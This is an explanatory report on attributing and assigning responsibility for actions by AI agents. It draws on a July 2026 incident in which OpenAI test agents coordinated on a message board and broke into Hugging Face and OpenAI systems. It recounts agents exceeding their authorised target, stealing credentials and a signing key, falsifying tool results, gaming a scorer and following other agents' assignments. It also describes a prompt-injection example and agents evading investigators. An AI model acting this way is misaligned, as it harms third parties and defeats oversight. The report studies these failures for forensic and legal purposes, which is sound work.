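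Wijk and colleagues used the larger set of transcripts to check the names on posts against the agents that wrote them, and found that each name usually referred to a single agent. On the morning of 13 July, however, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Anyone reading only the board would have attributed the action to the wrong agent until the correction appeared.

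The transcripts also showed which model each agent was using. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the roughly 700 attackers were instances of the research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which works out to about 665 and 35. The investigators can't exclude a small contribution from other models.

The proportions were different on the message board as a whole. Of the 1,196 transcripts in OpenAI's broader search, 122 (10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If both figures are about right, Sol instances that used the board were less likely than the others to join the attack. That doesn't show that Sol was more cautious, since its instances may have started at different times or had less time to work.

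These shares are also proportions of agents, not of actions or damage. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion, including the first theft of files from a production server, to the research model. Both companies' accounts depend on OpenAI's records of which model it ran in each test.

### Attribution when the names are gone

Sometimes an investigator has only a finished text, such as a report that several agents contributed to, with no names or logs attached. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a method that hides a signal in each agent's wording.

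The software gives each agent a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely each time the model chooses one. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with a register of the keys can test which key best fits the text.

In a simplified version, the key marks half of the possible tokens at each position as favoured. Unrelated text contains about 50% favoured tokens by chance, while the agent's text might contain 65%. In a passage of 200 tokens, the agent would use about 130 favoured tokens, and unrelated text would reach that number less than once in 50,000 passages. In a passage of 20 tokens, the agent would use about 13, and unrelated text would reach that number 13% of the time. With 1,200 agents to choose from, as in July, about 160 wrong keys would fit the short passage at least as well as the right one.

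If several agents wrote the text, the software checks it section by section to find where the best-fitting key changes. The researchers tested this on teams of four to six agents arranged in a chain, around a central agent, or in a branching structure. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. It also largely recovered the order of the agents' passages, although that order doesn't necessarily show who communicated with whom.

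The results were much worse in a test with all agent identifiers removed. Accuracy in identifying the right agent was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the baseline methods. Attribution at this accuracy is very weak evidence against a particular agent, because a random guess in a team of five would be right 20% of the time.

Suppose the method names agent A, is right 24% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four agents. The likelihood ratio is:

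`P(names A | A wrote it) / P(names A | another agent wrote it) = 0.24 / (0.76 / 4) = 1.26`

If all five agents were equally likely beforehand, the result would raise the probability that A wrote the text from 20% to only 24%, so it would still be about three times as likely that one of the other four did. The comparison with guessing is rough. The baselines scored below what guessing should achieve, which suggests that the measure is stricter than choosing one name from a list.

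The method would also be hard to use when investigating an attack. A command or file path allows little variation in wording, and a server log may contain no other text. Operators would have to install the keys before an incident, and anyone who obtained a key could imitate that agent's signal. If one agent copied another's script, the signal might identify the original author rather than the agent that ran it.

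### Testing whether a log names the right model

The model name in a log is usually just a label that a server returned. It could be wrong because the developer changed the model but kept the name, an intermediary substituted a cheaper model, or someone edited the log. An investigator can test the label by statistically comparing the logged outputs with known outputs of the claimed model, or by recomputing the logged outputs with that model.

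#### Statistical comparison

The investigator runs the claimed model on similar requests and checks whether its answers differ from those in the log by more than chance. In an invented example, the claimed model asks the user a question before acting in 20% of cases, while another model does so in 35%. The investigator decides in advance to reject the label if the logged model asked too often:

| Logged requests | Reject the label if the model asked at least | Correct label rejected | Wrong label accepted |
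|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 times | 3% | 60% |
| 100 | 28 times | 3% | 6% |

A small sample would miss most substitutions. Comparing the full wording of the answers would use more information than counting one habit, but the investigator would still have to balance missed substitutions against false alarms. One transcript may provide less evidence than its length suggests, because each action depends on the earlier ones.

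Rejecting a model label doesn't identify the model that was used, and the difference may have come from changed instructions or settings. Even if the label is accepted, a closely related model may have been used instead. That ambiguity would have mattered in July, when OpenAI was testing several internal models, and an ordinary customer could face the same problem after a small update.

#### Recomputation

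The investigator gives the claimed model the logged input and checks whether it produces the logged output. Requiring an exact match doesn't work well, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, no single answer made up more than 8% of the total, so comparing a genuine answer with one new run would have rejected the correct model at least 92% of the time.

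A better method is to give the model the logged text one token at a time and check the probability it assigns to each next token. In the same experiment, a log containing the rarer "New York City" would have one unlikely token, where the answers split, after 102 tokens that fit perfectly. Text from an unrelated model would probably contain many unlikely tokens.

The investigator still has to decide how many poor fits to allow, and should set the limit using genuine logs from the same model and settings. Even if the test accepts all of 100 further genuine logs, its true false-rejection rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To measure how often the test accepts the wrong model, the investigator must separately run it on logs from plausible substitutes.

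Recomputation also needs the complete input, which many agents' software doesn't store, and access to the model's token probabilities. For the July research model, only OpenAI could have provided that access. A good fit shows only that the model could have written the text. Someone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could have used it to write a false transcript, which would pass the test because Sol produced the words.

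### Signed identities and delegation records

A digital signature can link a message to a key much more reliably than wording or a chosen name can. The July agents came up with signing on their own. After the accidental impersonation on 13 July, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key and began signing its messages. Wijk and colleagues found 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the board's total, and at least 19 agents that had posted keys. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking.

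The signing scheme could show that two messages came from someone with the same key, but not who that was, because only the agent's own claim connected the key to the name. Wijk and colleagues did not link the valid signatures to an instance because they had not found the transcript of the agent that introduced signing. It was missing from their first dataset, and they had no time to look for it in the larger one.

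Companies can avoid this problem by issuing the keys themselves. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, gives each running program a short-lived signed identity. Operators can use SPIFFE for agents if they issue a separate identity to every instance and record which model each instance was running. If a whole service shares one identity, investigators can't tell from a valid signature which instance signed.

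An identity doesn't show on whose behalf the agent was acting. For that, software can use OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, on which the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules are also based. A 2020 extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange can put both the user and the agent in one token. For the wholesaler, the relevant part might be:

`{"sub": "clerk", "act": {"sub": "subagent-3", "act": {"sub": "mail-agent-17"}}}`

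This means that subagent 3 is acting for the clerk and that mail agent 17 acted before it. The storage company could record all three names instead of only the clerk's. But the extension doesn't require services to include earlier agents, and services must ignore those agents when deciding whether to allow a request. An investigator may therefore find that the software never filled in that part of the chain.

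Researchers have also proposed delegation tokens specifically for AI agents, with limits on what the agent may do. Nian and colleagues point out that these tokens cover the initial authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards. An investigator also needs a record of each action. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and signs a record of each one. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records identify the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

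Even a complete chain of valid signatures is reliable only if the signing keys are protected. On 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's package repository and obtained the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Any token they made with that key would have passed a signature check, although nobody at OpenAI had authorised it.

Even when nobody has stolen anything, a valid signature doesn't show why an agent made a request. If the wholesaler's agent signed its request for the customer list, the storage company could verify that the request came from mail agent 17, acting for the clerk. It couldn't tell from the signature whether the agent had misunderstood the clerk or followed the hidden line in the supplier's email.

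## What caused the action, and who is responsible for it?

To find out why the wholesaler's agent requested the customer list, an investigator has to trace the request back to its cause, which could be the clerk's instruction, the hidden line in the email, another agent, or several of these together. Legal responsibility is a separate question, because the person or company legally responsible for an action may not be the one that prompted it.

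### Where an action came from

Gruber and Hilgert suggest working backwards through the transcript from the action. The investigator looks for a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or some of the agent's own earlier reasoning that led to it, then puts the action in one of four classes. If the wholesaler's agent sent the customer list to a supplier, the classes would look like this:

- Directly instructed by the user: the clerk told the agent to send the list.
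- Derived from an ambiguous instruction: the clerk told the agent to send the supplier "whatever they need", and the agent decided that this included the list.
- Initiated by the agent: the clerk asked only for a reply about prices, and the agent added the list because it thought the supplier would find it useful.
- Indeterminate: the records don't show which of these happened.

None of the classes covers prompt injection, because the injected instruction comes from someone other than the user. An investigator could add a class for outsiders' instructions, but could apply it only with a record of what the agent had read.

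Suppose the wholesaler's software stores the text of each email in a separate retrieval log, and the transcript contains only the message's number:

| | With the retrieval log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's instruction | Answer the morning's mail from suppliers | The same |
| Email the agent opened | A request for prices, with a hidden request for the customer list | Message 14 |
| Agent's next action | Sends the customer list | The same |
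| Apparent origin | The hidden line | The agent |

Without the log, the agent seems to have sent the list on its own initiative. The correct class is "indeterminate", but the investigator will choose it only after noticing that the text of message 14 is missing. Wrongly concluding that the agent initiated the action shifts the blame from the author of the email to the wholesaler or the model's developer. Before drawing that conclusion, an investigator should check that the records include everything the agent had read before it acted.

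The opposite mistake is to assume that a hidden line in the email caused the action, when the agent might have sent the list anyway. Re-running the agent without the line can help test this.

### What an agent's stated reasons can prove

Gruber and Hilgert use the agent's reasoning to trace an action to its origin. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system for recording and investigating groups of agents. The system would store an agent's explanation of its behaviour but never count it as evidence of a cause.

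Both papers cite tests in which models failed to mention things that had influenced their answers, but the tests date from 2023 and 2025 and provide no error rate for the models in the July incident. Sardianos and colleagues also cite a warning that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

Silence about a cause is therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose a model mentions a hidden instruction in half of the cases where the instruction influences it, and never otherwise. If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the hidden line caused the action, and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to 33%:

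`0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33`

An agent's reasoning is better evidence of what caused an action when it fits both an earlier message and the agent's later behaviour. In July, an agent found email credentials in the sandbox and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board, and another agent, 38148c, vetoed the idea as social engineering. In its reasoning, the first agent then acknowledged the veto and told itself not to send the email, and it seems to have complied. This is good evidence that the veto changed its behaviour.

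The evidence about why 38148c had been looking for Hugging Face credentials is weaker. When it found them, its reasoning included a note to report to "MARB", so Wijk and colleagues think it was probably following an assignment from an agent called MARB051. They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not check it.

Some agents may not have had a precise motive. Wijk and colleagues found that many had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and hoped only to find something useful. A label such as "wanted the scorer's source code" can make an agent's reasons look more definite than they were.

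### When several agents cause the same harm

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each send the same stolen file to the same outsider. Under the but-for test, an agent's action caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Without A, the outsider would still have received the file from B and C. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so by this test none of the three caused the harm.

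In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that avoids this result. It asks how many other things would have to change before this agent's action made the difference between harm and no harm. If that number is k, the degree is:

`1 / (k + 1)`

A's email would be decisive only if neither B nor C had sent the file. That requires two changes, so k = 2 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same is true of B and C.

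These degrees are not shares of a total. If A had stolen the file, B had decrypted it and C had sent it, and nobody else could have done any of these things, each agent would already be decisive, so k would be 0 and each would have a degree of 1. Sardianos and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements of responsibility, so a court shouldn't treat a degree of 1/3 as a third of the blame.

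A missing record can change the result. If C's email is missing from the logs, A and B each appear to have a degree of 1/2. If B's is missing as well, A appears to be the only sender and so counts as the cause under the but-for test. With only two senders, one missing record would have been enough to make the other sender count as the cause, which it would not with complete logs.

### How HANSARD would investigate joint causes

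HANSARD is a design for investigating agents that may have interfered with the evidence. Its threat model has three kinds of adversary:

- An external attacker manipulates agents through material they read, such as emails, tool descriptions or stored memories.
- An agent expects an investigation and prepares for it, for example by writing innocent explanations or using hidden channels.
- Someone who controls part of the logging system omits, reorders or invents records.

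Sardianos and colleagues are particularly concerned about "attribution laundering", in which an agent divides a harmful act among interchangeable agents so that none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test. The July agents falsified tool results, but Wijk and colleagues report no sign that they divided the work to avoid blame. The same pattern can arise unintentionally when many agents work on the same problem, or when a company runs spare agents in case one fails.

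#### Recording and replay

Before the agents start work, the operator would seal a list of what the system will record and the known channels it can't record. An investigator could later use the list to tell whether a missing record had disappeared or had never existed. Separate recording programs would then log model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegations. They would number the entries so that a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence, although an action outside these channels would leave no gap.

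After an incident, investigators would replay the events with one agent removed and the others free to react. The effect of agent X is the fall in the probability of harm:

`v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)`

If the harm occurs in all 100 replays with A and in 40 of 100 without it, A's effect is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. HANSARD counts an agent as a cause if the lower end of the interval is above a threshold the investigators declared.

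Another agent might step in when A is removed, which would hide A's effect. The system therefore also searches for a set of recorded facts to hold fixed. Suppose A sent the file and B did nothing, but in the replay B sends it whenever A is missing. If B is kept inactive, as recorded, removing A prevents the harm, so the system identifies A as a cause. It reports the smallest number of agents that had to be held to their recorded behavior. If it finds no cause, it reports how large a set it tried and doesn't treat the result as proof that A wasn't a cause.

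This search can't help when all three agents sent the file. The method can only keep agents' actions as they actually happened, and B and C sent the file, so removing A still makes no difference. For the same reason, HANSARD doesn't use Chockler and Halpern's formula, which relies on changing what the other agents did.

#### The residual and the Shapley value

HANSARD has two further measures for this problem. The residual compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

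`ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)] / v(all agents)`

A residual near 1 means that the group was decisive but no single agent was. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the group's total effect among its members. Each agent's share is how much removing it reduces the harm, averaged over every possible order of removing the agents one by one.

The results for four invented cases show why an investigator needs all of these measures:

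| What happened | Causes the search finds | Residual | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all sent the file | None | 1 | 1/3 each |
| A sent it; B and C would have stepped in | A, after holding back B and C | 1 | 1/3 each |
| A stole it, B decrypted it and C sent it | A, B and C | −2 | 1/3 each |
| A stole it; B and C both sent it | A | 0 | A 2/3; B and C 1/6 each |

The Shapley value gives every agent 1/3 in three different situations. In the second row, two of those agents did nothing. In the last row, the residual is 0 although B and C were interchangeable, because A's large effect offsets theirs. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases.

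Missing records affect these measures too. If investigators have records of only one of the three senders, the residual falls from 1 to 0 and that sender's Shapley share rises from 1/3 to 1.

#### What HANSARD would allow an investigator to claim

HANSARD limits each conclusion according to the evidence behind it. An account pieced together from ordinary logs can only support hypotheses. Sealed records with proof of completeness can support a description of what the system recorded, but a claim about causes also requires replays. To name the person or company behind an agent, investigators would need matching evidence from independent recorders in different organisations.

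These limits would prevent some false accusations, but they seem too strict for the July case. Published accounts don't mention any sealed records of this kind, so HANSARD would probably have treated every finding as a hypothesis, even though OpenAI had confirmed that its models were responsible.

HANSARD is also only a design. Sardianos and colleagues have not tested it on an incident, and they don't know whether an operator could afford to run it at full scale. They recommend making no causal claim if a developer may have changed the model without notice.

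### How well can AI models find the decisive mistake?

Other researchers have tested a narrower form of causal attribution. They give a model the log of a failed task and ask it which agent was responsible and at which step that agent made the decisive mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a set of such logs called Who&When and compared three methods for finding the mistake. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log before answering. In the step-by-step method, it checks each step in order, and in binary search, it repeatedly narrows down the part of the log that contains the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, but made it harder to find the exact step.

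In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran these methods with newer models and added one of their own. DeFA first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for possible mistakes and follows their effects through the log before choosing the decisive one. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16 as the decisive mistake.

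These are the results for the 184 logs in Who&When, using the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's main advantage is in finding the exact step. It was only slightly better at getting within three steps of the right one than reading the whole log at once, and it was worse with one of the other two models tested. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best exact-step accuracy on Who&When, so the best method isn't settled. With DeFA's accuracy, an investigator would still identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases and the wrong step in almost half.

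One difficulty is telling the agent that made a mistake from those that passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the final answer. BLADE checks whether each agent used its information correctly. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the exact step at fault more often than the all-at-once method, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the set of logs. Mapping where information came from, without this check, gave mixed results.

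Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. DeFA named the correct agent in 85.4% of the logs that tested this and found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text logs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. But the inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple program looking at the reasoning in one step at a time could identify the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from two of the agent systems. For one of those systems, choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. A high score on these logs therefore doesn't show that a model can trace a cause from one step to another.

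These benchmarks also avoid the problem of the three senders. They use a form of the but-for test, defining the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. If no correction to a single agent's action would have done so, the case has no correct answer under this definition.

### Who was giving the orders in July 2026?

The July agents divided work among themselves. One of the main coordinators was the later PHASEONE agent, which took over the research of the agent that had started the message board. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to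 49%.

This 30% figure covers assignments of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the attack the coordinator caused. Most of the coordinator's assignments were about fooling the scorer. The agent that started the board had prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and other agents led the attack once it was under way. The coordinator assigned some work on the attack, partly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also host the test's target programs, but it seems to have lost interest when agents found no connection.

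It is also unclear how many agents attacked Hugging Face because another agent told them to. In the largely unchecked analysis of 100 agents' motives, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour. All 100 were from the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could have more than one reason.

The assignments could be persuasive. One agent promised to take down its target program, which would put its own task at risk, then tried to delay. Another urged it to honour the commitment because the results would help hundreds of agents. The first agent's reasoning suggests it eventually agreed, though the investigators didn't confirm that it went ahead. But an assignment didn't always determine what an agent did, and at least one agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

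An assignment from another agent, like a prompt injection, is an instruction that didn't come from the user. OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to exploit only one specified flaw in their target. Wijk and colleagues think some agents may have also treated requests on the board as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that earlier training to cooperate could explain this. Other agents clearly understood the limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

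### Who is legally responsible?

An AI agent can't pay damages or a fine, so legal responsibility has to fall on a person or company. The law doesn't have to assign that responsibility according to who helped cause the action. Whoever left the Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset helped make the attack possible, but that doesn't make them responsible for what the agents did with the credentials.

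Some argue that the operator should be responsible because it chooses the agent's task, tools and permissions. The wholesaler could have prevented the leak by not giving a mail-answering agent access to its customer list. Others object that an operator usually can't inspect or retrain the model, and may have no way to foresee how it will react to a hidden instruction.

Others would place more responsibility on the developer, which trained the model and can correct a weakness for every customer at once. But the developer may not know what an operator has connected the model to. If the model is freely downloadable, the developer can't withdraw copies people already have.

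Responsibility can also be divided. Sardianos and colleagues would trace each agent to the people or companies it acted for, then weigh how far each could have foreseen the harm and how much control it had. They relate control to the duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act, so it also matters who could have intervened. In the wholesaler's case, this approach would probably divide responsibility among both companies and the author of the malicious email, and it would require records from all of them.

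People also disagree about who should have to prove the cause. The proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases unless the defendant disproved it. This would have helped a claimant whose evidence was in the defendant's logs, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so holding either one responsible means holding OpenAI responsible. The coordinator's assignments don't change this, because the coordinator was one of OpenAI's agents. A negligence claim would depend mainly on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and it restarted the tests on 7 July after investigating an outage that their activity had caused. An estimated 30–40% of the test's targets could not be exploited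 in the permitted way, which gave many agents a reason to look for a way around the rules. This evidence is relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen, but Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so a court would need other evidence to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

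## Who controls the evidence, and what will a court accept?

To decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, a court would need evidence that OpenAI holds. This is a common problem with AI agents, because the developer has the model, its full reasoning and the records of which model ran. Outsiders can see these only if the developer agrees or the law compels it to hand them over. A judge then decides whether to admit the records, and a judge or jury decides how far to believe them.

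### The terms of the July 2026 investigation

Wijk and colleagues had no legal power to demand evidence. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to add the last question, and it set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI had handled its investigation.

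The investigators' visit to OpenAI's offices was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 15 August, for two days each time. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. As a safeguard, they stated at the front of the public version whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge. They said it had not.

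The investigators also say they knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A redaction statement cannot reveal this kind of pressure.

### Should access be compulsory?

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works. In a New York Times report (republished by The Indian Express), he said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure better indicates how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

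Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disputes that trade secrets justify such limits. She points out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

Air-crash investigation is a useful comparison. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, takes charge of the flight recorders and decides what to publish. Manufacturers supply technical staff, who work under the board's direction. Investigators can examine evidence without making it public. For example, the law restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings. The law also bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to fear cooperating, but victims have to build their case from the underlying evidence.

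METR itself wants more than it got in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access it proposes:

| | July 2026 investigation | METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | No access to the research model | Ability to run every model involved |
| Transcripts | About 285 at first, about 1,300 by the third visit | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident |
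| Staff | Nine researchers | Interviews with staff |
| Training data | Outside the agreed questions | Searches for similar incidents during training |
| Time | Six days | Weeks or months for a full investigation |

The investigators reply to the critics that early, voluntary access was very valuable and that it widened when they asked for more. OpenAI more than quadrupled the number of transcripts it supplied and let them process text ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in the New York Times report that their view of the incident had changed in big ways over the six days. They did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

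Three outsiders published a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack, probably sooner than anyone could have got the same data through a court. But the account would have been seriously incomplete if OpenAI had kept the visit to the original two days, and OpenAI alone decided to extend it. We think voluntary access is worth having where no law requires it, but it is a poor substitute for legal powers when the developer expects the evidence to hurt it.

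### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a fatal car crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not find data that were on its own servers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent to look for a dropped phone. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

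The car automatically put its camera video and other data into a "collision snapshot" and uploaded it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui explain in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This was normal for a Tesla after a crash.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, including the Autopilot computer, which had held the snapshot. A technician told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, testified that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, which could have destroyed what was left of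 the snapshot.

The police kept the computers, and the plaintiffs recovered them in 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data. In October, he worked from a forensic copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

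Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), drawing on the trial transcripts, reports that the copy also contained the snapshot's file name, SHA-1 hash and exact location on Tesla's servers, which allowed the plaintiffs to demand the server logs. In May 2025, facing a hearing on sanctions, Tesla produced the file and logs showing that it had been on the servers since 18:16 Pacific time (21:16 in Florida) on the day of the crash, two minutes after the crash time given by Thadani and Siddiqui.

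The hash let the plaintiffs check that Tesla's file was the one the car had sent. SHA-1's known weakness mattered little here because the car had created the file automatically.

The accounts don't fully agree about the server copy. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. Tesla may have had more than one copy, which would explain how it could still produce the file.

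Electrek accuses Tesla of lying, while Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to repay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. Her finding deserves more weight than Electrek's accusation, but it does not prove that Tesla made an honest mistake.

Tesla and the plaintiffs still disagreed about blame after the data were recovered. The data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, which at a steady 62 mph is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that it proved the car had failed to warn its driver.

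In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence about the missing data was prejudicial and irrelevant (Fortune, 2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

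Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The plaintiffs defended the verdict there in September 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), and in November Tesla was still urging the court to overturn it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court could still overturn the verdict, but Curley describes the appeal as a dispute over whether the driver or the car caused the crash.

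The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept a physical object with traces of the missing file. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have nothing similar, since the developer's copy is on servers that no outsider can take away and examine. For each exchange, an operator can store the developer's request number and a hash of the content. These records would make it hard for the developer to deny that the exchange happened, though they couldn't recover a deleted transcript.

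### Duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to create logs and keep them. In US civil cases, the main rule on lost electronic evidence instead penalises parties that fail to preserve records they already have. The table gives the position in December 2026. It uses "developer" and "operator" for the companies that the AI Act calls the provider and the deployer:

| Rule | Main duty | Status |
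|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 19 | The developer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The operator keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Postponed to the same dates |
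| AI Act, Article 73 | The developer of a high-risk system reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models document and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) | Parties take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once they expect a lawsuit | In force since 2015 |

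Six months is longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI and Anthropic keep most API data by default. Article 73 would also help investigators by requiring a developer to tell the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's causes.

These duties would still miss many agents. "High-risk" covers specific uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't include the wholesaler's mail-answering agent. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The logging duties probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's July test, which was supposed to take place in isolation.

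#### When a party loses evidence

Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace the information. The rule doesn't require anyone to create a log. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order whatever is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The court can tell the jury to assume the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information.

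Suppose one of the wholesaler's customers writes on 1 March that it will sue over the leaked list. The wholesaler should immediately stop any automatic deletion, copy its disks and ask the developer to preserve its data. If the developer's copy had expired on 20 February, before the wholesaler had any reason to expect a claim, the wholesaler would not normally have broken the rule. It might have broken the rule if it let its own runtime log expire on 2 March. The developer isn't a party to the lawsuit, so it usually has no duty to preserve anything for the case until it receives a subpoena.

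In the Tesla case, the snapshot was later found, so it was not "lost" under Rule 37(e). Courts have other powers to deal with late evidence.

Shutting down an agent quickly can also destroy evidence, as Srinivasan and Paramadilok found when they tested the shutdown of suspicious programs. The rule requires only reasonable steps, so a company could argue that stopping an attack had to come first. That argument would be weaker if delaying the shutdown by a fraction of a second could have saved the evidence.

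### Getting a log admitted in a US court

Suppose the wholesaler sues the person who sent the malicious email and wants to use the storage company's log. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the wholesaler needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the wholesaler claims it is. It can, for example, use Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that produced the log and showing that the system gives accurate results.

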